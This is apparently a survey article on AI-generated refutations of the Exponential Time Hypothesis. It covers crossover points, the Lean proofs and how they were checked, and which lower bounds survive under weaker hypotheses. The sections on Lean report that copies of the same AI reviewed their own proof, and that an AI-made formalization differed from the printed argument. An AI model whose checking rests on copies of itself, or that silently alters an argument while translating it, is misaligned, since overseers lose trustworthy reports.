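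### What a usable algorithm would need

Majdoddin argues that a small crossover point requires the exponent per edge bit to fall as a power of K rather than a power of log K. In a simplified model, an exponent of K^(−0.1) would reduce the crossover point for general 3-SAT from a number with thousands of binary digits to one with at most 234. A recursion could achieve such a decrease if each level multiplied K by a constant instead of squaring it, but grid algorithms cannot do this.

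The definition of rewrite-and-merge algorithms excludes configurations that connect three or more groups of a merge, and these might let e(K) decrease faster. Nobody has found suitable pieces for them. The pieces would have to be few, and the algorithm would have to build their tables in time close to the tables' size. Even then, the time needed to read the tables would keep e(K) from falling below 2/K. With the present translation, an algorithm that reached this limit would gain nothing until K exceeded 6,000 and the formula had around 40 million variables.

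Such an algorithm would also refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), the weaker conjecture that Brunner and colleagues discuss. SH says that no algorithm solves satisfiability on inputs of length L in 2^{L^{1−ε}} time for any constant ε > 0. With K a fixed power of the number of clauses m, the algorithm would run in 2^{m^{1−c}} time for some constant c > 0.

Majdoddin's lower bound does not apply to OpenAI's Appendix D, where the obstacle is the size of the constants. Nobody has shown that these constants must be large.

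### Practical SAT solvers

Neither algorithm is useful for practical SAT solvers in its present form. Most solvers set one variable at a time, simplify the formula and backtrack when a clause fails, using heavily engineered rules to choose the next variable. Their worst-case running time is exponential, but formulas from applications often have structure that lets the solvers finish much sooner.

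Exact counters also do far better than their worst-case bounds. Dias and Lima looked at random benchmark formulas with 50 variables and 218 clauses. Exhaustive search, which OpenAI's algorithm would resort to at this size, would try 2^50 assignments. A standard method that eliminates variables one by one would need tables with at least 2^34 entries. Counters such as sharpSAT and d4, which store the counts for separate parts of a formula and reuse them, routinely handle formulas of this size.

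More computing power would not change this. At Majdoddin's lowest crossover point, 2^417 clauses, both Anthropic's algorithm and its competitor would take more than 2^(10^125) steps. The formulas people want to solve, including those that encode the search for an encryption key, are far smaller.

The new technique gives a small gain without a huge network in one case, the four-node contraction from the earlier section, which takes about N^3.93 steps instead of N^4. For N = 1,024, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 1.6, before counting the overhead of the fast matrix multiplication it depends on. At that size, each of the four tables would already have a billion entries.

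## What the Lean proofs establish

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a Lean proof of a theorem that contradicts ETH, and Lean accepts both. ETH is therefore false even if the papers contain mistakes, provided at least one of the formal theorems means what complexity theorists would take it to mean. OpenAI's formal theorem gives a slightly slower running time than the theorem in its paper. Anthropic's covers the main theorem of its paper.

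### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, theorem statements and proofs. A person or AI can use any amount of automation to find a proof, but Lean then converts the proof into a single expression that records every step. A small program called the kernel checks that expression against the theorem statement. If the kernel works correctly, any proof it accepts is valid, regardless of who wrote it or how.

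A proof may also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathematicians who work in Lean normally allow three: that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and that related objects can be treated as a single object. One command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Lean's placeholder for a missing step, "sorry", appears in this list as an extra axiom, so the command also shows whether a proof is unfinished.

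The kernel can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) describes one from July 2026. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted the proof because of a missing check on one unusual kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. The original file had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, but only in a week-old version with an unrelated bug. The false proof needed both bugs to pass both checkers, so agreement between up-to-date versions of two checkers is much stronger evidence than acceptance by one.

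No checker can verify that a theorem statement expresses what its author meant. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give the example of a theorem named "primes are odd", which states that every prime number equal to 4 is odd. The theorem is true only because no prime equals 4, so it establishes nothing about primes. Lean's kernel still accepts it because the proof matches the formal statement.

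Errors of this kind may be more common than kernel errors. In *The Footprint Moved*, Artificial Wasteland audited 26 Lean files behind the pages of its own website. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

One safeguard is to put the theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, describes this setup for the disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. A short file states the theorem using only Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, and a tool called comparator confirms that the full proof establishes exactly that statement from the three usual axioms. This prevents a familiar term from being redefined unnoticed in a long proof, but a person still has to read the short file to check the statement.

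A theorem about a fast algorithm also has to include the running time, which formalizations often leave out. In *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), for example, Lean checks the value that one of the algorithms computes, but the proofs about its time and space are in ordinary prose. A formalization like that could not disprove ETH, because exhaustive search also gives the correct count.

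### OpenAI's formal theorem

OpenAI's formal theorem is about counting the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula exactly, for any fixed k. According to Popular AI, which summarizes the document that OpenAI published on the theorem's scope, the running time is

L^{O(1)} · 2^{O(n(log log n)²/√log n)},

where L is the length of the input. The theorem is about a machine that stores its data in cells on tape, and it also bounds the amount of tape by a polynomial in L. On such a machine, time is the number of steps before it halts, and space is the number of tape cells it uses.

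A reader has to check these definitions, because a careless one could make the theorem trivial. The machine receives the formula in a canonical encoding, a fixed way of writing it as a string of symbols. If the encoding added 2^n blank symbols to every formula, even exhaustive search would run in time polynomial in L. The machine model matters just as much, because a machine that could multiply and divide integers of any length in one step could solve satisfiability in polynomially many steps. A tape machine cannot do such arithmetic in one step, because each step changes only a fixed number of cells.

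Stefan Szeider of TU Wien examined the formal statement the day after the announcement and concluded that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker but still subexponential bound. He did not judge the proof, which the Lean kernel checks.

The weaker bound is enough to refute ETH. The hypothesis, as Molter states it, rules out time 2^{cn} · L^{O(1)} for some constant c > 0, so it already allows for a polynomial factor in L. It remains to show that OpenAI's exponent falls below cn for every c > 0 once n is large enough. Let C be the constant hidden in the O, and write log₂ n = 4^j. Then √log₂ n is 2^j and log₂ log₂ n is 2j, so the exponent divided by n is

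C · (2j)²/2^j = 4Cj²/2^j.

Since 2^j grows faster than j², this tends to zero for every C. A constant factor covers smaller n, so the algorithm runs in time 2^{cn} · L^{O(1)} for every c > 0, which contradicts ETH.

The printed bound has one factor of log log n instead of two, so the same calculation gives 2Cj/2^j. With C = 1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| log₂ n | Exponent divided by n, formal bound | The same, printed bound |
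|---|---|---|
| 4^4 = 256 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4^8 = 65,536 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 4^16 ≈ 4.3 × 10^9 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |
| 4^32 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 | 10^−6 | 1.5 × 10^−8 |

*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* cites an outside estimate that the formal bound offers an advantage only above about 10^2389 variables. This is where n(log log n)²/√log n falls below n with natural logarithms, so the estimate assumes C = 1. With the actual constants, the crossover is far higher.

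The formal theorem does not include the sharper bound, as OpenAI acknowledges in the scope document. Appendix D of the paper proves that bound. The difference may be due to timing, since OpenAI had finished the Lean proof by 17 October and the manuscript is dated 25 October. A team also spent ten days rewriting a "completely unreadable" first version of the text before its release, according to an account in *Science* that Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites.

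Some later results depend on the part that OpenAI did not formalize. Wu and Wang's lower bound for circuits with large symmetric gates, for example, adapts the contraction theorem in Appendix D, so anyone who relies on that bound has to trust the printed argument.

### Anthropic's formal theorem

Anthropic's main theorem bounds the running time in the number of clauses and the number of variables, n. Novaknown reports that the Lean proof covers the main theorem, so the formal result has the same exponent as the one in the paper. The bound in n contradicts ETH directly, by the calculation above with one fewer factor of log log n.

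AI models wrote the Lean proof, and Anthropic says in the paper that other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one, a comparison Anthropic distinguishes from "a mechanical check". Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could compare it with the paper, but said in an appendix that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet done so.

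None of this affects the kernel's check of the proofs. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so Lean would have rejected a file with a faulty step, however many copies of Claude had approved it. But the kernel does not check whether the formal text matches the printed one. Copies of one model are likely to misread a definition in the same way, so their agreement that the texts match is weak evidence that an expert would agree.

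If the formal statement differed from the printed theorem, Lean would have checked a proof of a different result. If only the proofs differed, the theorem would still be true, but anyone reusing a lemma from the paper could not assume that Lean had checked it.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. They warn that an AI can easily change the meaning of an argument while translating it into something Lean accepts. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in arbitrary mathematical prose, but this matters little for ETH, whose statement is short and uses terms with textbook definitions. The Navier–Stokes mismatch is a better reason for caution about the printed ETH proofs, especially since that result also came from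 OpenAI in the same autumn.

Some numerical evidence suggests that the Lean proof follows the same route as the printed proof in Anthropic's paper. Tulsyan calculated a crossover point of 2^33858 clauses from the lemmas in the Lean development, and Majdoddin obtained the same number from the recursion as printed. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin treats the agreement as an independent check of the calculation. The number depends on the group sizes and error allowances at every level, so a Lean proof based on a different recursion would probably have given a different one.

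### Replays and the machine model

By 7 November, volunteers had rerun both Lean proofs under independent checkers, and both passed, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*. The July bug had made this an obvious precaution. The article does not list the axioms the proofs use, but anyone can print them from the published files.

Both Lean proofs count the steps of an abstract machine, while the papers state running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Neither company had formalized the translation from its machine to a standard one. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher who builds his tools with Claude, pointed this out on the day of the announcements. On 6 November he reported Lean checks that supply this translation for both proofs, along with a formal running-time bound for the ordinary-computer model.

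If the companies' machine models were reasonable, ETH would still be false despite the gap, because standard models can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Even if a simulation cubed the running time, 2^{o(n)} would become 2^{3·o(n)}, which is still subexponential. Toledo's checks are useful because they rule out an unreasonable model, in which a single step does too much work.

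Some other formalizations have built-in protection against bad definitions. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) uses the same definition of universality to prove that certain machines are universal and that others are not. If every machine satisfied that definition, or none did, one of these results would be false. The ETH theorems only establish that a fast algorithm exists, so a model of computation that is too powerful would not contradict them.

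Novaknown lists several limits of Toledo's checks, drawn from Toledo's own records. Some steps between the models are still in prose, and the files he checked are modified copies of the companies' originals. Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs, and another agent, rather than a person, approved the supporting library. Toledo also notes that the match between the Lean definition of ETH and the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

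### Human readers

Few people have publicly reported doing that reading. Szeider checked OpenAI's statement, and Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Anthropic's statement has therefore had less outside scrutiny than OpenAI's. But the companies published separate formal theorems, and ETH could still be true only if both were wrong in a way that mattered.

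The printed proofs take far longer to check. On 28 November, Novaknown wrote that no person had confirmed either one, and the three experts examining OpenAI's result had not set a date for a report. The lack of human confirmation matters little for the refutation itself, because the Lean kernel has checked complete proofs, but it matters more for OpenAI's sharper bound.

An error in a running-time analysis can go unnoticed for a long time. László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two graphs have the same structure had been public for 14 months when Harald Helfgott found a serious error in its running-time analysis in 2017. The algorithm was slower than Babai had claimed, but he repaired it within days.

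Dias and Lima studied Appendix D closely to find its constants, but did not assess its proofs. One inequality in the appendix holds only for enormous inputs. This does not invalidate the asymptotic bound, which concerns only sufficiently large inputs.

Researchers have also found shorter refutations of ETH. Computational Complexity linked to simplified proofs by O'Donnell and Kintali in October, and Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages in November. Cook quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own and that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions and to formalize proof sketches. An expert can now check by hand that ETH is false by reading those 18 pages instead of OpenAI's 67.

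## Which hardness results survive under a weaker hypothesis

Many lower bounds derived from ETH still follow, with slightly smaller exponents, from the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), an older and weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH remains open because refuting it would take a far larger reduction in running time than the algorithms that refute ETH achieve.

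Both companies' general bounds divide the exponent of exhaustive search, n, by about √log n/log log n. An algorithm that refuted SH would have to divide it by n^ε for some constant ε > 0, and n^ε eventually outgrows every power of log n. The new exponent is therefore o(n), but for every constant ε > 0 it is larger than n^{1−ε} once n is large enough, so these bounds do not refute SH. For example, with 2^1024 variables and a hidden constant of 1, the new algorithms divide the exponent by 3.2, while n^0.01 is about 1,200. With 2^65536 variables, they divide it by 16, while n^0.01 is about 2^655.

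### Two statements of the same hypothesis

Stearns and Hunt compared problems by their power index, the infimum of the numbers α for which some algorithm solves the problem in O(2^{L^α}) time on inputs of length L. A problem has power index 1 if its best possible running time is 2^L, 2^{L/1000} or 2^{L/log L}, and index 1/2 if it is 2^{√L}. Problems with polynomial-time algorithms have index 0. SH is the conjecture that SAT, with clauses of any length, has power index 1, meaning that no algorithm solves it in O(2^{L^{1−ε}}) time for any constant ε > 0.

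On 27 October 2026, the day after the announcements, Scott Aaronson and Michael Lampis each proposed a version closer to ETH, now called Weak ETH, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in O(2^{n^{1−ε}}) time for any constant ε > 0. That day, Manurangsi posted a revision of a 2016 paper, *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph*, that adopts the same hypothesis under the name Almost-ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov had already used "Weak ETH" in 2017 for a weaker claim, that 3-SAT takes at least 2^{n^c} time for some c > 0. Partly to avoid this confusion, the MIT Hardness Group (Brunner and colleagues) recommends the older name SH.

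They also proved that SH and Weak ETH are equivalent. SH measures a formula by its length, while Weak ETH uses its number of variables, so the proof has to handle long clauses and large numbers of clauses.

The Tseitin encoding from the first section breaks up long clauses by treating each clause as a small circuit of "or" gates. It turns a formula of length L into a 3-SAT formula with O(L) variables and clauses. Let s = n + m be the size of a 3-SAT formula. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^{s^{1−ε}} time would then solve SAT in 2^{O(L^{1−ε})} time and refute SH. Conversely, the length of a 3-SAT formula is proportional to s, so a SAT algorithm that runs in 2^{O(L^{1−ε})} time would solve 3-SAT in 2^{O(s^{1−ε})} time.

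Getting from a bound in s to a bound in n takes more work, because a formula can have about n³ clauses. For such a formula, 2^{s^{0.9}} is about 2^{n^{2.7}}, far worse than exhaustive search. Sparsification reduces the number of clauses, but the usual version, with a constant parameter η, produces up to 2^{ηn} formulas, and listing them can take longer than 2^{n^{1−ε}}. The proof therefore sets η = n^{−δ} for a small constant δ, so that η shrinks as n grows. This gives at most 2^{n^{1−δ}} formulas, each with O(n^{1+Cδ}) clauses, where C depends only on the clause length k.

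Suppose that 3-SAT had a 2^{s^{1−ε}} algorithm. Running it on every sparse formula would take time with an exponent of order

n^{1−δ} + n^{(1+Cδ)(1−ε)}.

Both exponents are below 1 if δ is small enough, which contradicts Weak ETH. For example, the first section's bound of (k/η)^{3k} clauses per variable gives C = 9 for 3-SAT. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the two terms are n^{0.99} and n^{0.981}. The best choice, δ = ε/(1 + C(1 − ε)), is about 0.011 here. Reducing the exponent of s by 0.1 therefore reduces the exponent of n by only about 0.01, but this is enough because Weak ETH rules out every constant reduction. The other direction is immediate because n is at most s.

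Manurangsi proved the step from clauses to variables for 3-SAT. The ETH Group at the University of California, San Diego, extended it to every fixed clause length k ≥ 3. Brunner and colleagues added the connection to SH and a counting version, and checked that sparsification remains fast enough when its parameter shrinks with n.

SH is equivalent to similar statements about many other satisfiability problems. In 1978 Thomas Schaefer proved that every problem built from a fixed, finite set of true-or-false constraint types is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. For each NP-complete problem of this kind, SH holds exactly when no algorithm solves the problem in O(2^{n^{1−ε}}) time for any constant ε > 0. One such problem asks for an assignment that makes exactly one variable true in each three-variable clause.

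### How lower bounds carry over

The main theorem of Brunner and colleagues converts reductions into lower bounds. Suppose a reduction turns every 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of another problem with size N at most s^{b+o(1)}, where b is the blowup exponent. If SH holds, then for every constant ε > 0 no algorithm solves the other problem in time

2^{O(N^{1/b−ε})},

even with an extra factor polynomial in the input length. The proof is a substitution. On an instance of size s^b, an algorithm with exponent N^{1/b−ε} has exponent s^{1−bε}, so the reduction followed by the algorithm would solve 3-SAT too quickly.

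When a proof chains several reductions, their blowup exponents multiply. The reductions may take up to 2^{O(s^α)} time for some constant α < 1, instead of polynomial time. N can also be a quantity other than input size, such as solution size, which gives lower bounds for parameterized algorithms. The theorem makes precise Lampis's earlier observation, from 27 October, that many ETH-based bounds survive with an arbitrarily small loss in the power.

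3-Coloring is the problem of giving each vertex of a graph one of three colours so that adjacent vertices differ. The textbook reduction starts with a triangle whose vertices define the colours "true", "false" and "neutral". Each variable adds two adjacent vertices, for x and ¬x, both joined to the neutral vertex, so one of them is true and the other false. Each clause adds six vertices, wired so that a valid colouring exists only if at least one of the clause's literals is true. The graph has N = 3 + 2n + 6m vertices, which is 27 for the example formula from the first section. The blowup exponent is 1, so SH rules out 2^{O(N^{1−ε})} time.

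ETH implied that 3-Coloring on N vertices could not be solved in 2^{o(N)} time, and that bound is now false. The problem can be written as a 4-SAT formula with 2N variables, using two variables to encode the colour of each vertex. One clause per vertex excludes the unused fourth combination, and three clauses of four literals per edge keep its ends from having the same colour. The new algorithms solve this formula in 2^{O(N log log N/√log N)} time. The bound from SH is still open, and it allows the exponent to shrink only by factors smaller than any fixed power of N.

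For Hamiltonian Cycle on planar graphs, the blowup exponent is 2 because the reduction may have to remove on the order of s² edge crossings. SH therefore rules out 2^{O(N^{1/2−ε})} time. For example, a 2^{N^{0.49}} algorithm would solve 3-SAT in 2^{O(s^{0.98})} time. Known algorithms take 2^{O(√N)} time, so the power 1/2 is still optimal if SH holds.

The old bound for this problem, which ruled out 2^{o(√N)} time, no longer has a proof but may still be true. As Computational Complexity pointed out two days after the announcements, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. Encoding the planar problem directly as a formula takes at least about N variables, so solving it even in 2^{N/√log N} time would take far longer than 2^{√N}.

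The table gives more examples from Brunner and colleagues and omits factors polynomial in the input length. N is the number of vertices or points.

| Problem | Size of the instance | Time ruled out under ETH | Time ruled out under SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Coloring, Independent Set | O(s) | 2^{o(N)} | 2^{O(N^{1−ε})} |
| Hamiltonian Cycle on planar graphs | O(s²) | 2^{o(√N)} | 2^{O(N^{1/2−ε})} |
| Terrain Guarding: watch a jagged landscape with few guards | O(s³) | 2^{o(N^{1/3})} | 2^{O(N^{1/3−ε})} |
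| Shortest tour through points in d-dimensional space, d ≥ 2 | O(s^{d/(d−1)}) | 2^{o(N^{1−1/d})} | 2^{O(N^{1−1/d−ε})} |
| Subgraph Isomorphism on forests: find one forest inside another | O(s log s) | 2^{o(N/log N)} | 2^{O(N^{1−ε})} |
| Graph Homomorphism: map one graph to another, keeping edges | O(s/log s) | 2^{o(N log N)} | 2^{O(N^{1−ε})} |

### Lost logarithmic factors

ETH gave different bounds for Subgraph Isomorphism on forests, 3-Coloring and Graph Homomorphism, with exponents of N/log N, N and N log N respectively. SH gives the same bound for all three, because its bounds allow a factor of N^ε in the exponent for arbitrarily small ε, and N^ε grows faster than any logarithmic factor.

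This matters most for bounds that rule out removing a logarithm from the exponent. For Graph Homomorphism, trying all maps between two graphs takes about N^N = 2^{N log N} time, and ETH implied that no algorithm could reduce this to 2^{O(N)}. SH does not rule this out, because such an algorithm would only solve 3-SAT in 2^{O(s/log s)} time. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* explains, SH rules out an exponent of s^{0.99} but allows s/log s. Many parameterized bounds have the same problem, which led Stefan Szeider to propose a separate hypothesis about finding cliques in k × k grids.

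Xiaoyu Li proposed a more precise family of hypotheses in a paper of 29 October on what the refutation means for learning theory. For a constant c > 0, the hypothesis is that no randomized algorithm solves SAT in time

2^{L/(log L)^c},

where L is the total number of literals. Smaller values of c give stronger hypotheses. The new algorithms take 2^{O(L/√log L)} time, which refutes the hypothesis for every c below 1/2 and leaves it open for c ≥ 1/2. Researchers had used this kind of assumption before. Chen, Rothblum, Tell and Yogev derived results on removing randomness from algorithms by assuming a similar bound for true quantified Boolean formulas, a problem at least as hard as SAT.

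Li's hypothesis with c = 0.9 would restore the lost bound for Graph Homomorphism, because it rules out 2^{O(s/log s)} time for 3-SAT. But it is much easier to refute than SH, because a 2^{O(L/log L)} algorithm would refute Li's hypothesis for every c below 1 but not SH. Anyone who wants to keep a logarithm in a lower bound has to guess how much more the new methods can be improved.

### Approximation

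The coarser scale of SH can help with approximation problems. The goal in Max-3-SAT is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Irit Dinur's version of the PCP theorem, a central result on the hardness of approximation, turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a new one with at most m times a power of log m clauses. If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the new one. Otherwise, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction ρ of the new clauses.

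Under ETH, the additional logarithmic factors weakened the bound, so researchers often assumed Gap-ETH, a stronger hypothesis that even distinguishing satisfiable formulas from formulas with such a gap takes exponential time. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT also makes this distinction, so Gap-ETH is false too. Under SH, no separate gap hypothesis is necessary because the ε in the exponent absorbs the logarithmic factors. Manurangsi and, later, Brunner and colleagues conclude that, under SH, no algorithm can distinguish the two cases in O(2^{m^{1−ε}}) time. This also rules out approximating Max-3-SAT within any constant factor below 1/(1−ρ) in that time.

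The new algorithms change less for exact solutions of Max-3-SAT. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, they are subexponential in n only when the number of clauses is at most a constant times n. Sparsification, the usual step for dense formulas, does not remove this limit because it preserves only satisfying assignments, and the best assignment in Max-3-SAT may violate some clauses.

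Densest k-Subgraph is a harder case. Given a graph with N vertices, the task is to choose k of them with as many edges between them as possible. The best known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an answer only within a factor of about N^{1/4} of the optimum, but nobody has proved that even a constant factor is NP-hard. Before the refutation, Manurangsi had ruled out a factor of N^{1/(log log N)^c}, for some constant c, under ETH. The revised theorem rules out a factor of

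2^{(log N)^{1−ε}}

for every constant ε > 0, assuming Weak ETH. This is a little smaller than the old factor but still larger than any fixed power of log N. It holds even if the graph contains a clique of k vertices, in which case the optimum includes every possible edge.

The reduction begins with a formula from Dinur's construction and makes a vertex for every assignment to every set of ℓ variables. Two vertices are adjacent if their assignments agree where they overlap and together violate no clause. A satisfying assignment to the formula gives a clique because its restrictions to the sets of ℓ variables are all compatible.

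If the formula is unsatisfiable, every full assignment violates many clauses. A random set of ℓ variables contains about ℓ²/2 pairs, so for large ℓ it almost always includes two variables from the same violated clause. A vertex that gives those two variables their values in the full assignment cannot be adjacent to one that gives the clause's third variable its value in that assignment. Manurangsi uses this to show that any k vertices, where k is the number of sets of ℓ variables, have at most a fraction 2^{−Ω(ℓ⁴/n³)} of the possible edges among them. Ω denotes a lower bound up to a constant factor.

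With ℓ = n^{0.9}, the graph has at most 2^{2n^{0.9} log n} vertices, so a polynomial-time algorithm would solve 3-SAT in 2^{O(n^{0.9} log n)} time, contradicting Weak ETH. The fraction of edges in the unsatisfiable case is at most 2^{−Ω(n^{0.6})}, which gives a factor above 2^{(log N)^{0.6}}. Values of ℓ closer to n bring the exponent of log N closer to 1. Known reductions extend the result to several other problems, including Quadratic Knapsack and Steiner k-Forest.

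### Counting

The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic count satisfying assignments, so they also refute #ETH, the version of ETH for #3-SAT. The corresponding weaker hypothesis, #SH, is that no algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula of length L in O(2^{L^{1−ε}}) time. SH implies #SH, but #SH could be true even if SH is false, because counting satisfying assignments may be harder than deciding whether one exists.

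It certainly is harder for 2-SAT, unless P = NP: a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a 2-SAT formula is satisfiable, but a fast algorithm for #2-SAT would also solve #3-SAT. Bannach, Demaine, Gomez and Hecher turn any 3-SAT formula F into two 2-SAT formulas, G₁ and G₂, such that

#F = #G₁ − #G₂.

Both have size proportional to that of F. So if #SH holds, no algorithm can solve #2-SAT in O(2^{(n+m)^{1−ε}}) time, even when each variable occurs in at most a constant number of clauses.

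Under #SH, an older and apparently weaker proof would have been nearly enough, because #SH is too coarse to capture logarithmic factors in the exponent. Christian Hoffmann showed in 2010 that, under #ETH, counting independent sets takes at least 2^{Ω(n/log³ n)} time, which implies the same bound for #2-SAT. Radu Curticapean later removed the logarithmic factor using block interpolation, a considerably more elaborate technique.

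The results also hold for randomized algorithms that give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, under the randomized version of the relevant hypothesis. Sparsification may call such an algorithm on very many formulas, and a single wrong answer could make the final answer wrong. Repeating each call and taking the most common answer makes it unlikely that any of the calls gives a wrong answer, and increases the running time by only a polynomial factor.

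### Whether to believe SH

One argument for SH is that the new algorithms are far from refuting it. Replacing a factor of √log n by n^{0.01} would take a much larger improvement than any made since the announcements. The tensor-network method in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* handles constraints far more complicated than clauses, but its exponent is still of order n/√log n.

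The methods may still be able to go further despite this distance. Dias and Lima proved a lower bound of 2^{c√n}, with a constant c > 0, for one version of OpenAI's interpolation, but that bound would still allow a saving of a fixed power of n.

A sceptic would answer that people believed ETH for much the same reasons. They had failed for decades to find a faster algorithm, and many apparently unrelated problems had turned out to be equally hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes Bill Gasarch's explanation, written two years earlier, of why he believed several hardness conjectures. For P ≠ NP, he listed the many failed attempts to solve NP-complete problems quickly, the fact that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, and his own opinion. He found the consequence for all of NP more persuasive than the failed attempts.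 For 3SUM, which asks whether three of n given integers add up to zero, he regretted that no comparable theorem supported the conjecture that no algorithm takes much fewer than n² steps.

SH is in between by Gasarch's standard. An algorithm that refuted it would speed up many problems, but only those that translate efficiently enough into 3-SAT. For example, a 2^{s^{0.9}} algorithm for 3-SAT would beat a 2^N exhaustive search only if the translation had a blowup exponent below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Computational Complexity noted in October that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^{n^{o(1)}} time.

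Failed attempts to find faster algorithms are also much weaker evidence of hardness than they used to be. ETH had withstood 27 years of such attempts when AI models disproved it, so people's failure to find a 2^{n^{0.99}} algorithm is weak evidence about what such models might find. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) takes the recent refutations as a reason to look for lower bounds that rely on no hypothesis. Current techniques are far from proving such bounds for general computers, and a proof of SH would also prove P ≠ NP.

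The best available reason to believe SH is therefore that the new algorithms are far from refuting it, which justifies only moderate confidence. As with ETH, the lower bounds that assume SH are useful even to people who doubt it, because beating one would also give a SAT algorithm that saves a fixed power of the exponent.

### What would remain if SH failed

If a 2^{O(L^α)} algorithm for some α between 0 and 1 refuted SH, researchers could still conjecture that the power index of SAT is at least some smaller positive number β. The transfer theorem would then work with β/b in place of 1/b. For example, β = 1/2 would rule out 2^{O(N^{1/4−ε})} time for Hamiltonian Cycle on planar graphs, but the known 2^{O(√N)} algorithms would no longer be provably close to optimal.

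Some hardness results would survive faster 3-SAT algorithms than others would. Manurangsi's reduction to Densest k-Subgraph takes at least about 2^{m^{3/4}} time, even to rule out a constant factor, so it would establish nothing if 3-SAT had an algorithm that fast. An earlier reduction by Braverman, Ko, Rubinstein and Weinstein takes only about 2^{√m} time. It rules out a much smaller factor, some constant above 1, but it would still work if the best possible 3-SAT algorithm took 2^{m^{3/4}} time.

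A different kind of fallback is the hypothesis of Marek Cygan and colleagues that no algorithm solves SAT with arbitrarily long clauses in 2^{(1−ε)n} time, up to a factor polynomial in m. The new algorithms do not refute it, since their bounds in n apply only to fixed k. But no suitable sparsification lemma exists for clauses of unlimited length, so the hypothesis does not yield lower bounds for other problems in the way ETH did.

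The weakest power-based hypothesis, which Lokshtanov called Weak ETH in 2017, is that SAT has a positive power index. It rules out quasipolynomial algorithms for SAT, which run in time 2^{O((log L)^c)} for a constant c. If this hypothesis failed too, Brunner and colleagues suggest classifying problems by the smallest possible c. A finite value for SAT would give every problem in NP a quasipolynomial algorithm, and P = NP would hold if and only if some algorithm for SAT achieved c = 1.

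## Consequences for parameterized and exact exponential algorithms

The algorithms that refute ETH also solve many other problems faster, and the refutation removes the basis for many lower bounds. Both effects depend largely on how compactly a problem translates into 3-SAT. If a graph problem on n vertices translates into a formula with O(n) variables, it can be solved in subexponential time. If the formula has n log n variables, the new algorithms save too little time to help.

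### Problems that inherit the new algorithms

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane worked out in 2001 which problems would become easier along with 3-SAT. They used the class SNP, which contains problems of the form "is there a set S such that a fixed condition holds for all vertices u, v, …?", where the condition involves only a constant number of vertices at a time. For example, S is a vertex cover if, for all u and v,

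u and v are not adjacent, or u ∈ S, or v ∈ S.

If a Boolean variable for each vertex represents its membership in S, each edge gives a clause with two literals. Any other SNP condition likewise becomes a set of clauses of bounded length. The companies' bounds in n hold for any number of clauses.

The 2001 paper connects these problems through subexponential reduction families. For every ε > 0, such a family contains a reduction that runs in at most 2^{εn} time and may produce many instances, each with size parameter O(n). Sparsification is the main example. Every problem in SNP reduces to 3-SAT in this way, so a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT gives one for every problem in SNP.

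Vertex Cover, Independent Set and k-Set Cover also limit the size of S. In the 2001 paper, k-Set Cover asks for a small set of elements that meets every given set, where each given set has at most k elements. A circuit can check the size limit by adding the N membership bits in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, until one total remains. Level j has about N/2^j additions of j-bit numbers, so the circuit needs about 2N one-bit additions in total. The resulting 3-SAT formula has O(N) variables, so Vertex Cover can be solved in time 2^{O(N log log N/√log N)}. A classical preprocessing step shrinks any Vertex Cover instance to at most 2k vertices, where k is now the allowed size of the cover, so the problem can also be solved in time 2^{o(k)}, up to a polynomial factor in N.

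*Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (Chen, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) went beyond SNP to problems with clauses of unlimited length. Its main example, exact-one hitting set, is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. The task is to select elements from an r-element set so that each subset in a given family contains exactly one of them. Short clauses can forbid choosing two elements from the same subset, but requiring at least one takes a clause as long as the subset. Splitting all these long clauses into short ones could add about r² variables.

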